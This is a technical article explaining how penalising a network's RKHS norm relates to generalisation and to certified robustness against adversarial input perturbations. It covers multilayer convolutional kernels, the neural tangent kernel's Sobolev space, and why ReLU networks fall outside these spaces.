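# Penalising a neural network's RKHS norm for stability and adversarial robustness

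## Kernels, function norms and the two problems they are meant to solve

Regularisation builds a preference for simpler functions into a model's training, so that the model does more than reproduce its training examples. One long-established form comes from kernel methods, which predate today's deep neural networks. It measures a function's complexity by its norm, or length, in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions in which abrupt variation makes the norm large. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2019) proposed applying the same measure to deep networks to address two problems.

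One problem is overfitting on small training sets. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small learned filters across an image or a sequence, typically have more parameters than there are training examples. Such a network can match all its training labels and still predict badly on new inputs. Large datasets reduce overfitting, but labelled examples are scarce in fields such as biology.

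The other problem is instability. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, no larger than some bound ε, that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error. Its size may be measured as its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) or as the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), and under either measure it can be too small to see. Mairal (2019), in lecture slides also titled *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates the problem with an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed on paper and photographed with a smartphone. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated ε.

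The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the procedure looks for the point within distance ε where the loss is highest, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that increase the loss and moves back within distance ε whenever a step goes beyond it. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that adversarial training requires far more computation than standard training and can involve unfavourable trade-offs.

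### What to penalise

Both problems concern how a function behaves away from the exact points on which it was fitted, and regularisation addresses them through a single objective. Given training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, one looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ Ω(f).

The first term is the average loss L, for instance the squared error. Ω(f) measures the complexity of f, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much fit to give up for simplicity. For a neural network, the difficulty is choosing Ω.

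Mairal lists three commonly used methods and judges them insufficient. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Early stopping ends training before the network has completely fitted its examples. Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss (or, equivalently for plain gradient descent, shrinks every weight slightly at each step). Only weight decay explicitly has the form λΩ(f), and even there Ω depends on the weights and not just on the function they compute. For example, in the network f(x) = v·max(0, ux), the weights u = 1, v = 1 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.1 define the same function, but the sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

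Ideally, a measure would be a property of f itself and stay small when f(x) and f(x′) are close for all similar inputs x and x′. This requires a definition of "similar", which a kernel provides.

### Kernels and the functions they define

A kernel K(x, z) takes two inputs and returns a number expressing their similarity. It must be symmetric, and for any finite set of points and any coefficients cᵢ the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative. This second condition, called positive definiteness, guarantees that K can be written as an inner product K(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩, where Φ maps inputs into a feature space. The feature space may have infinitely many dimensions, but calculations need only the values of K.

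The RKHS of K consists of the functions that are linear in these features, f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, where f is the same function on both sides. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) takes Φ(x) to be the function K(·, x), which gives the similarity of every other point to x. The features are therefore functions that belong to the same space as f, and the inner product of f with K(·, x) is the value of f at x. This is the "reproducing property" in the name.

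The space itself contains all weighted sums f = Σᵢ αᵢK(·, xᵢ), for any finite choice of points and weights, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩. For a finite sum, expanding the inner product term by term and using ⟨K(·, xᵢ), K(·, xⱼ)⟩ = K(xᵢ, xⱼ) gives

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = αᵀKα,

where K on the right stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between the points. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS, so whoever picks the kernel has also picked which functions count as complex.

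The simplest case is the linear kernel K(x, z) = xᵀz. Here Φ(x) is x, the functions are f(x) = wᵀx, and ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w. For w = (3, 4) the norm is 5. Weight decay and the RKHS penalty are the same for this model.

The norm also has a geometric meaning here. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For wᵀx it equals ‖w‖, and the ratio reaches this value when the input moves along the direction of w. The margin of an example is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the decision threshold or, with several classes, the highest score among the other classes. If the threshold is zero and w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖ = 5, so an example with margin 10 lies at distance 10/5 = 2 from the decision boundary, and no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 2 can change its predicted class.

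A deep network applies several weight matrices in turn, with a nonlinear function after each, so it has no single vector w to measure. For one layer, the nearest counterpart of ‖w‖ is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. This is the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

The Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)) with width σ, produces curved functions. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kanagawa and colleagues express the squared norm ‖f‖² as a constant times the integral of |f̂(ω)|² exp(σ²‖ω‖²/2), where f̂(ω) is the component of f at frequency ω (its Fourier transform). With σ = 1, the exponential weight is about 1.6 at frequency 1 and about 270,000 at frequency 5, so rapid oscillation greatly increases the norm. Every function in this space is infinitely differentiable, which rules out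 functions with a corner or a jump.

Other kernels allow less smooth functions. In one dimension, the RKHS norm for the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/h) is comparable to the combined size of a function and its first derivative, so the RKHS includes functions with corners.

### Kernel ridge regression

With a kernel in hand one can set Ω(f) = ‖f‖² and take the squared error as the loss. The resulting method, kernel ridge regression, minimises

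(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

over the whole RKHS. The search space may be infinite-dimensional, but the solution always has the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), with one coefficient per training example. To see why, split any candidate f into a part built from the functions K(·, xᵢ) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every training point, so it does nothing for the fit, and it adds to the norm. The best f therefore has no remainder. This result, the representer theorem, holds for other losses too, and Yadav and colleagues use the name kernel machine for any predictor of this form.

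Substituting the sum into the objective turns it into a quadratic function of α, in which the penalty appears as λαᵀKα. The minimum is at

α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y,

with I the identity matrix. So the norm enters the training objective exactly, and finding the best function amounts to solving n linear equations. As λ shrinks to zero the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest RKHS norm among those that fit every label. When K is invertible its coefficients are α = K⁻¹y, and putting these into αᵀKα leaves

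‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

### Two points with opposite labels

A case with two training points shows what the norm responds to. Take inputs on a line, a Gaussian kernel of width 1, and labels +1 and −1. If the points are a distance d apart, the kernel matrix has ones on its diagonal and k = exp(−d²/2) elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by y = (1, −1) gives (1 − k)y, so K⁻¹y = y/(1 − k), and therefore

‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/(1 − k).

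At distance 1, k = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607, so ‖f‖² ≈ 2/0.393 ≈ 5.08 and the norm is about 2.25. At distance 0.1, k = exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.9950, so ‖f‖² ≈ 2/0.00499 ≈ 401 and the norm is about 20. The labels are the same at both distances. If both points were labelled +1, the denominator would be 1 + k, and the norm would be about 1.1 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 0.1.

Any function that passes from +1 to −1 over a distance d has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/d, which is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second. The norm is just above this bound in each case. The underlying inequality, which bounds changes in prediction by the norm, holds well beyond two points. The interpolant for the close pair also takes large values away from the two points. Its coefficients are about +200 and −200, which produce two tall bumps that nearly cancel, and the function reaches roughly +12 and −12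 one unit to either side of the pair. For the pair at distance 1, the interpolant never exceeds about 1.4 in absolute value.

These norms depend on the kernel. For a Laplace kernel with h = 1, k is exp(−d), and the same calculation gives norms of about 1.8 and 4.6. A norm of 20 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the kernel.

With λ = 0.01 instead of zero, kernel ridge regression gives α = y/(1 − k + 2λ), and the predictions at the two points shrink from ±1 to ±(1 − k)/(1 − k + 2λ). For the distant pair, the predictions become ±0.95 and the norm falls slightly to 2.1. For the close pair, the predictions drop to ±0.20 and the norm falls from 20 to 4, but both predictions keep the correct sign. The penalty worsens the fit where fitting the labels closely requires a steep function, which is useful if one of the two labels is a mistake but harmful if the classes really do lie that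 close together.

The evidence that a heavier penalty makes a kernel machine harder to attack is mixed. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines lost accuracy more gradually under attack than networks with standard training on most of the image datasets they tried. The attacks had been tuned for networks, which might make the kernel machines look more robust than they are, but the researchers think this unlikely. When they varied the penalty weight λ, robust accuracy barely changed until λ was very large, at which point accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell. Changing the kernel had a clearer effect, with shorter length scales increasing robustness and smoother kernels reducing it. Penalising the norm exactly therefore does not guarantee robustness if the kernel is poorly suited to the task.

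For deep networks, the exact penalty λ‖f‖² is well defined but cannot be computed. Bietti and colleagues work with a multi-layer kernel whose RKHS contains convolutional networks, provided their activation functions are replaced by smooth approximations. A network in that space is given by its weight matrices, so there are no coefficients α with which to compute the norm as αᵀKα, and evaluating the kernel is also intractable. They therefore train with quantities that bound the norm from below or above.

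## Which function space contains a trained network

A network has an RKHS norm under a given kernel only if that kernel's space contains the network. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is max(0, t), which has a corner at zero. On an interval containing zero, ReLU has a finite norm under the Laplace kernel, but the corner excludes it from the Gaussian kernel's space.

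A norm penalty for deep networks therefore needs a kernel whose RKHS contains them. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) constructs one for convolutional networks, and Bietti, Mialon and colleagues later based their penalties on it. A second candidate, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), comes from the theory of very wide networks.

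### The multilayer convolutional kernel

The kernel has the same layout as a CNN. Its input is a signal x₀ that assigns a vector to every location u, such as the three colour values at each point of an image. Each layer k turns the map xₖ₋₁ into a new map xₖ in three steps.

Patch extraction gathers all the values in a small window around each location. With a 3 × 3 window on a colour image, a patch z holds 27 numbers.

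Kernel mapping replaces each patch z by its feature vector φₖ(z) under the kernel

Kₖ(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ κ(u),

where u is the cosine of the angle between the two patches. The function κ is a power series κ(u) = Σⱼ bⱼuʲ with no negative coefficients, scaled so that κ(1) = 1 and its slope at 1 is also 1. One choice is κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), for which bⱼ = 1/2ʲ⁺¹. Another is exp(u − 1), which reduces to a Gaussian kernel for patches of length 1. The first condition on κ gives φₖ(z) the same length as z. The second makes φₖ a non-expansive map, one that never increases the distance between two points.

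Pooling averages the feature vectors of neighbouring locations, with Gaussian weights that fall off with distance.

The next layer extracts its patches from the resulting map. Each "pixel" of that map is an element of an RKHS, usually with infinitely many dimensions, and a patch is a collection of these elements. The next kernel is still well defined because it depends only on the lengths and inner products of patches, which can be computed from the kernel values of the layer below. After n layers, the feature map Φ(x) is the final map xₙ, and the multilayer kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the final maps for x and x′, summed over all locations.

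Φ contains no learned weights, because everything learned is in f. In an ordinary CNN, by contrast, the features in the last hidden layer depend on the training data. Bietti and Mairal show that the original signal can be recovered from Φ(x) as long as each layer's subsampling factor does not exceed its patch size. So for any two different inputs, the space in principle contains a function that gives them different values.

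### How a filter becomes an element of the space

A CNN computes the inner product ⟨g, z⟩ of a filter g with each patch z, then applies an activation function σ to the result. We can see when the kernel's space contains this operation by considering patches of norm 1 and writing σ as a power series, σ(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuʲ.

The kernel has an explicit feature map. For each degree j, it lists all products of j coordinates of z, scaled by √bⱼ. The power ⟨g, z⟩ʲ is linear in those products, because it equals the inner product between the degree-j products of g and those of z. So σ(⟨g, z⟩) is linear in the features, with the degree-j products of g, scaled by aⱼ/√bⱼ, as its coefficients. The squared length of this coefficient vector is

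c(‖g‖²) = Σⱼ (aⱼ²/bⱼ) ‖g‖²ʲ.

If the sum is finite, the filter with its activation belongs to the RKHS, and its squared norm is at most c(‖g‖²). The norm can be smaller than this bound because several coefficient vectors can define the same function, and the RKHS norm is the length of the shortest one.

The ratio aⱼ²/bⱼ determines which activations qualify. With κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), the coefficient bⱼ halves with every degree, so dividing by it gives high powers more weight, and aⱼ must shrink quickly. ReLU has a corner at zero and therefore no power series there, and Bietti and Mairal state that it is outside these spaces because it is not smooth enough.

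For patches of other lengths, the function in the space is ‖z‖σ(⟨g, z⟩/‖z‖). The multiplication and division by ‖z‖ would cancel for ReLU, since doubling its input doubles its output, but they do not cancel for a smooth σ. The activation in these networks therefore depends on the patch's length as well as the filter's response. With a linear last layer, Φ(2x) = 2Φ(x), so every function in the space doubles its output when its input doubles. The networks have no biases, the constants that ordinary networks add before each activation, because adding them would generally break this rule.

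The reproducing property extends the construction to deeper layers. Let f₁ʲ be the element of the first layer's space that represents filter j. Its inner product with the feature vector of a patch is the activation of filter j on that patch. A second-layer filter is a weighted combination of these activations over a window, so it can be represented by combining the elements f₁ʲ with the same weights. Pooling is linear, so it commutes with the inner product. Applying the activation gives elements f₂ⁱ of the second layer's space, and the same steps repeat up to the final linear layer. The resulting element f satisfies f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩ for every input x and is the CNN itself.

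### Building the norm bound from the weights

The same recursion bounds the norm. Let Fₖ stand for all the elements fₖⁱ of layer k taken together, with ‖Fₖ‖² the sum of their squared norms. For the first layer,

‖F₁‖² ≤ c(‖W₁‖_F²),

where ‖W₁‖_F² is the sum of the squared first-layer weights. Each later weight matrix can stretch the combination it receives by at most its spectral norm ‖Wₖ‖ (for a convolution, the root mean square of the spectral norms at the different positions in the window). The activation then applies c again:

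‖Fₖ‖² ≤ c(‖Wₖ‖² ‖Fₖ₋₁‖²).

The final layer multiplies the bound by the norm of its weight vector, so ‖f‖ ≤ ‖wₙ₊₁‖ ‖Fₙ‖. An earlier bound in the same paper has a factor equal to the number of filters in each layer, which makes it very large for wide networks. The version with spectral norms removes that factor.

To treat a layer's filters together, its derivation uses the inequality c(t₁) + c(t₂) ≤ c(t₁ + t₂), which Bietti and Mairal justify by saying that c has no negative coefficients. That is not enough if c has a constant term. For c(t) = 1 + t, the left side is 2 + t₁ + t₂ and the right side is 1 + t₁ + t₂. The step is valid when σ(0) = 0, because c then has no constant term. A smoothed ReLU usually has a small positive value at zero, so the proof needs either a shift that makes σ(0) zero or an additional term that grows with the number of filters.

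How fast the bound grows with depth depends on c. If the activation and the kernels are linear, c(t) = t and the bound on the squared norm is the product of the layers' squared norms, so three layers with squared norm 2 give a bound of 8. If the kernel function and the activation are both exp(u − 1), then c(t) = exp(t − 1). With one filter per layer, the bound then stays at 1 at any depth if every layer has squared norm 1. When the squared norms are 2, it is 2.7 after one layer, 84 after two and about 10⁷³ after three.

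Bietti and Mairal note that the true norm may be much smaller than this upper bound, and that other researchers have found bounds based on spectral norms too pessimistic as predictors of generalisation. They still expect ordinarily trained CNNs to have large norms, because adversarial perturbations change these networks' predictions so easily. In the later work on regularisation, the upper bound is the reason for limiting spectral norms during training.

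Bietti and Mairal also describe convolutional kernel networks, a class of models that avoids the weight-based bound. These networks approximate the feature map itself by projecting φₖ(z) at each layer onto the span of a limited number of reference patches, which gives finite-dimensional vectors. The prediction is linear in the last layer's features, so ordinary weight decay on that layer controls the norm. However, the projection loses some information about the signal, and the approach requires training this architecture instead of a standard CNN.

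### The gap between smooth activations and ReLU

Most practical CNNs use ReLU, so they are not themselves in the RKHS. Bietti and colleagues start from a ReLU network f without biases and note that the RKHS contains a network with the same architecture and weights but smoothed activations. They then use the letter f for both networks, although the two may give different predictions, and express the "hope" that penalties derived for one will work on the other. No theorem connects the two networks, so the case for the penalties on ReLU networks is experimental, even where the inequalities behind them are exact for the smoothed network.

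It might seem that one could close the gap by smoothing less and less. The norm prevents this. Consider one way of rounding the corner: average max(0, u + noise) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The result approaches ReLU as s shrinks, and it has a power series that converges everywhere. For the kernel with κ(u) = 1/(2 − u) and a filter of length 1, the formula for c gives these upper bounds on the norm:

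| Smoothing width s | Largest difference from ReLU | Upper bound on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | about 170 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | about 40 million |

The filter's response u lies between −1 and 1 here, so an activation of width 1 barely resembles ReLU, and one of width 0.2 still differs from it visibly.

These are upper bounds, so the norm itself could grow more slowly, but it must still grow without limit. Suppose the norms of ever sharper versions all stayed below some number B. In a Hilbert space, any such bounded sequence has a subsequence whose inner products with each fixed element converge to those of a single limit element, which also has norm at most B. The inner product with φₖ(z) is the function's value at z, and these values converge to those of the ReLU unit. The limit would therefore be the ReLU unit, which is not in the space. The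 same argument applies to a whole network whenever its ReLU version lies outside the multilayer kernel's space.

A ReLU network therefore has no norm in this space that could be estimated more accurately by reducing s. The norm of the smoothed stand-in depends on the chosen amount of smoothing. But the unit's steepest slope never exceeds the length of its filter, no matter how small s becomes. Lower bounds on the norm, such as this slope, remain meaningful for the original network, but they become less informative about the norm as the smoothing decreases.

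Bietti and Mairal also handle ReLU networks directly, without a kernel. They bound how much a network's prediction changes under small deformations of the input, using the product of spectral norms in place of ‖f‖. A small RKHS norm also limits the error on new data, by a standard theorem, but the product of spectral norms does so only in combination with further terms.

### The space of the neural tangent kernel

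The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network f(x; θ) is K(x, x′), the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights θ at inputs x and x′. When K(x, x′) is large, a training step on x′ also moves the prediction at x. In a finite network, the kernel changes as the weights move. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random initial weights, it stays fixed, and training the network by gradient descent on the squared error amounts to kernel regression.

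Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study this limit for fully connected ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and inputs in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ. They start two identical copies of the network and take the scaled difference of their outputs, so that the initial prediction is exactly zero. They also append a constant 1 to each input, which brings biases into the first layer. The limiting kernel is then an explicit combination of two functions of the angle θ between the extended inputs:

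κ₀ = 1 − θ/π and κ₁ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The second of these is also among the kernel functions that Bietti and Mairal allow for patches.

Hou and colleagues show that the RKHS of this kernel is a Sobolev space. A Sobolev space of order s contains the functions for which

∫ (1 + |ξ|²)ˢ |f̂(ξ)|² dξ

is finite, where f̂(ξ) is again the component of f at frequency ξ. (For a function on the cube, one takes the extension to all of space that makes the integral smallest.) When s is a whole number, this means that all derivatives up to order s have finite mean square. For the NTK, s = (d + 1)/2. The two norms are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other.

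The proof maps the cube onto part of a sphere, where Chen and colleagues had characterised the kernel in 2024, and then to flat space. Both maps are smooth and invertible, so they preserve the Sobolev class. The last step uses the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − z‖), which has the same Sobolev space. The term κ₀ decreases linearly as the angle grows from zero, so the NTK, like the Laplace kernel, has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. The order s does not depend on the number of layers, so additional depth changes the constants in the equivalence but not the space.

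For one input dimension, the order s is 1, which is why corners are allowed. The order rises with the dimension. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so s is about 1,537. A function in that space must have well over a thousand derivatives, which is a severe requirement for a kernel meant to describe networks built from functions with corners.

### Why a single ReLU unit lies outside

We can use the Sobolev description to test whether the space contains a single unit, f(x) = max(0, w·x + b), which has a corner along the plane w·x + b = 0. Suppose this plane passes through the inside of the cube. Near any point of the plane inside the cube, f has a corner in the direction of w and is constant in every direction perpendicular to w.

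Multiplying f by a smooth bump that vanishes outside the region does not affect membership of a Sobolev space, so it is enough to examine the product. In the directions along the plane, the product is smooth and its high frequencies die out quickly. In the direction of w, the second derivative has a spike at the corner, and a spike contains all frequencies in equal strength. Two integrations divide by the frequency ω twice, so |f̂| falls like 1/ω². The integral in the Sobolev norm therefore behaves at high frequencies like

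∫ ω²ˢ · ω⁻⁴ dω,

which is finite only if 2s − 4 < −1, that is, if s < 3/2.

Since s = (d + 1)/2, one input dimension gives s = 1, and the unit is in the space. Two dimensions give s = 3/2, where the integral diverges logarithmically, and it diverges faster in higher dimensions. So for d ≥ 2, a ReLU unit whose corner crosses the cube has no finite norm in the NTK's space. Neither does any finite ReLU network that isn't linear on the whole cube, because the network is piecewise linear, and near a typical point where two linear pieces meet it looks like a linear function plus a multiple of one unit.

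Rounding the corner to a width h cuts off frequencies above roughly 1/h, which makes the norm finite. With d > 2 inputs, the norm grows like h^(−(d − 2)/2) as h shrinks, so with ten inputs each halving of h multiplies it by about 16.

This is compatible with the claim that wide ReLU networks train like NTK regression, because two functions can be very close in value everywhere while only one has a finite norm. The kernel predictor is in the space, but the finite network that approximates it has many very small corners and is outside. Hou and colleagues bound the difference between the two predictions, and their bound shrinks with the width m like m^(−1/12) √(ln m). This is slow, since halving the bound takes 4,096 times the width, even ignoring the logarithm. The result does not cover networks whose internal features change substantially during training, which Hou and colleagues leave for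 future work.

Random features also show that a single ReLU unit lies outside the RKHS. A random-features network has one hidden layer, whose units have directions v drawn at random from the unit sphere, and only its output weights are trained. In the limit of many units, the functions it can represent are averages of a(v) max(0, v·x̃) over all directions v, where x̃ is the input with a 1 appended. The squared RKHS norm of such a function is the smallest mean of a(v)² among the weightings a that produce it. A single unit would need all the weight on one direction, which is impossible for a weighting with a finite mean square.

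One can only spread the weight over a small share q of the directions. Then a(v) = 1/q on that share, and the norm is at most 1/√q. For directions within 10 degrees of the target, this bound is about 11 with two inputs and about 18,000 with ten. The RKHS of a kernel built as an average of ReLU units therefore contains none of the individual units. Bietti and Mairal, citing a 2017 paper by Francis Bach, note that random Fourier features, a standard approximation that uses randomly drawn waves, also do not lie in the RKHS.

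### Norms outside Hilbert space

One reply is that the corners are harmless and the norm is at fault. The squared weights in an RKHS norm penalise concentration on one direction, but a trained network concentrates its weight on the directions it has found useful. Absolute values do not have this effect. Write a network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x̃), with every vⱼ of length 1,

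and define its norm as the smallest possible value of Σⱼ |cⱼ| over all ways of writing f like this, including limits of such sums. A single unit now has a norm of at most 1 in any dimension. Every function in the random-feature space has a finite norm here too, because the mean of |a(v)| is never larger than the root mean square.

The functions with finite norm form a Banach space, which has a norm but no inner product. Because |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times the length of x̃, the norm controls the function's value at each point, as it does in an RKHS. This property makes the space a reproducing kernel Banach space. As in an RKHS, the norm also limits how much the prediction changes between inputs. Each unit's output changes by at most the distance between two inputs, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖x − x′‖.

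This norm also explains what weight decay does in such a network. A unit with output weight c and input weights v, including its bias, contributes |c| ‖v‖ to the norm and c² + ‖v‖² to the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. The sum c² + ‖v‖² is at least 2|c| ‖v‖, with equality when |c| = ‖v‖. Multiplying c by a positive number and dividing v by the same number does not change f, so the smallest sum of squares that rescaling can reach is 2 Σⱼ |cⱼ| ‖vⱼ‖. The two versions of v·max(0, ux) with sums of squares 2 and about 100 both have |v||u| = 1, and training with weight decay favours the balanced version, whose sum is 2.

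Most of the convenience of kernel ridge regression is lost. The proof of the representer theorem relied on orthogonality, which requires an inner product. Without one, solving n linear equations no longer gives the best function. Finding the directions vⱼ requires a non-convex search, which can stop at a solution that is not the best. The best solution also need not be unique. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their midpoint (½, ½) all have an absolute sum of 1, but the midpoint has a Euclidean length of only 0.71, which is why a squared penalty singles out one answer.

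The definition above also covers only one hidden layer. In a deep CNN, later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input, and filters are shared across locations. A norm for such a network must account for both properties. The multilayer kernel does this, but only for smoothed networks. Its feature map is fixed, and the norm has an explicit bound in terms of the weights.

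## Why a small norm limits how far predictions move

The norm ‖f‖ limits how much f can change over a given distance in feature space. If the feature map does not stretch distances, the same limit holds for distances between inputs. An input whose score is far from the decision threshold therefore keeps its predicted class under any sufficiently small perturbation. Each step holds only under certain conditions, which some common kernels and attacks do not meet.

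### From the norm to a guaranteed radius

Subtracting the reproducing property f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩ at two inputs gives f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

This stability inequality needs very little. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, notes that it holds on any set of inputs, even one without a distance of its own, because the kernel supplies one:

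‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

But an attacker changes pixel values, so the limit must also hold in ordinary Euclidean distance. It does if Φ is non-expansive, meaning ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ and two inputs a distance r apart, the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2exp(−r²/(2σ²)), which is at most r²/σ². Φ is therefore non-expansive when σ ≥ 1.

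For the multilayer convolutional kernel, Bietti and Mairal check the three operations of a layer separately. Patch extraction, suitably normalised, preserves length, and pooling is an average, so neither increases distances. In the kernel mapping, κ has no negative coefficients, so its slope between −1 and 1 never exceeds its slope at 1, which is 1. It follows that κ(u) ≥ u, and therefore

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2‖z‖‖z′‖κ(u) ≤ ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2‖z‖‖z′‖u = ‖z − z′‖².

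A sequence of non-expansive maps is itself non-expansive, so the result holds at any depth.

Now take a binary decision with threshold zero and a correct label y of +1 or −1. The margin is y f(x), and a perturbation δ can reduce it by at most ‖f‖‖δ‖. The decision cannot flip as long as

‖δ‖ < y f(x)/‖f‖.

The right-hand side is the guaranteed radius, which Bietti and colleagues call the normalised margin.

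For the interpolant of two oppositely labelled points at distance 1, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the margin at each point is 1 and the norm is 2.25, so the guaranteed radius is 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44. The true distance to the boundary is 0.5, because by symmetry the function crosses zero at the midpoint. Using the kernel distance directly, without converting it to a Euclidean bound, raises the radius only to 0.455. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which assumes the worst case, that Φ(x) moves exactly against the direction of f. For the pair at distance 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.0499 and the true distance is 0.05.

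Using this radius as a certificate requires the norm or an upper bound on it. Dividing the margin by a lower bound on the norm gives a number that may exceed the true safe distance. The function must also belong to the RKHS, so for the multilayer kernel the guarantee covers a smoothed network but not the original ReLU network.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, a network has one score function fₖ per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The prediction can change from the correct class y to a rival j only if the difference f_y − f_j falls to zero. That difference is itself a function in the RKHS, so no perturbation shorter than

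min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖f_y − f_j‖

can change the predicted class. The class with the second-highest score does not always set this limit. Suppose one rival is 1 point behind and its difference function has norm 2, while another is 2 points behind with norm 10. The corresponding distances are 0.5 and 0.2, so the lower-scoring rival determines the radius.

Bietti and colleagues penalise the sum ‖f₁‖² + … + ‖f_K‖² over all K classes. If we call this sum S², then ‖f_y − f_j‖² ≤ 2(‖f_y‖² + ‖f_j‖²) ≤ 2S², which gives a guaranteed radius of margin/(√2 S). This formula is simpler than the pairwise one, but looser. If ten score functions each have norm 1, it guarantees a radius of about margin/4.5, while the pairwise formula guarantees at least margin/2.

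### Norm and margin scale together

Dividing f by ten divides both its norm and every margin by ten. The predicted classes and the guaranteed radius stay the same, so a small norm is evidence of stability only when it is small relative to the margins.

In kernel ridge regression on the pair of points 0.1 apart, the penalty cut the norm to a fifth but shrank the predictions in the same proportion, so the guaranteed radius stayed at 0.0499. With two oppositely labelled points, the penalty can only rescale the function.

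With a third point, the function's shape can change. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1, and the kernel is again Gaussian with width 1. The minimum-norm interpolant has norm 12.1, so its guaranteed radius at each point is 0.08. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 lowers the norm to 0.77 and the score at the two outer points to 0.29. Because the norm falls proportionally much more than the score, the guaranteed radius at those points rises to 0.38. However, the middle point now has a positive score, so it is misclassified.

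When the kernel changes as well, the ratio of margin to norm needs a correction. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the guaranteed radius is σ times that ratio. Refitting the two points at distance 1 with different widths gives:

| Kernel width σ | Norm of the interpolant | Guaranteed radius | True distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

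The smallest norm gives the weakest guarantee, even though the decision boundary stays the same. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, kernel machines with shorter length scales were more robust, so the guaranteed radius is a poor basis for choosing a kernel width.

### When the feature map stretches distances

No weaker condition than non-expansiveness of Φ would guarantee the Euclidean bound for every function in the RKHS. For any two inputs x and x′, the function (Φ(x) − Φ(x′))/‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ has norm 1, and its values at x and x′ differ by exactly the kernel distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖. If that distance is larger than the Euclidean distance between x and x′ for even one pair, this function violates the bound.

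If the slope of κ at 1 is some ρ > 1, the kernel mapping stretches distances by at most √ρ per layer. Bietti and Mairal use ρ = 1/0.65² ≈ 2.4 in their experiments on handwritten digits, because larger values of ρ tend to improve classification. The guaranteed radius must then shrink by a factor of 1.54 per layer, which compounds to a factor of 2.4 over their two layers and would reach about 74 over ten.

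For other kernels there is no limit. With the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − z‖), the squared kernel distance is 2 − 2exp(−r), which is close to 2r when r is small. The kernel distance therefore behaves like √(2r). At r = 0.01 it is 0.14, or 14 times the input distance, and the ratio keeps growing as r shrinks. Fiedler proves a general version: if the kernel is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L, then

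|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2L) ‖f‖ √‖x − x′‖.

A function whose changes obey a square-root bound of this kind is Hölder continuous with exponent ½, a weaker property than being Lipschitz.

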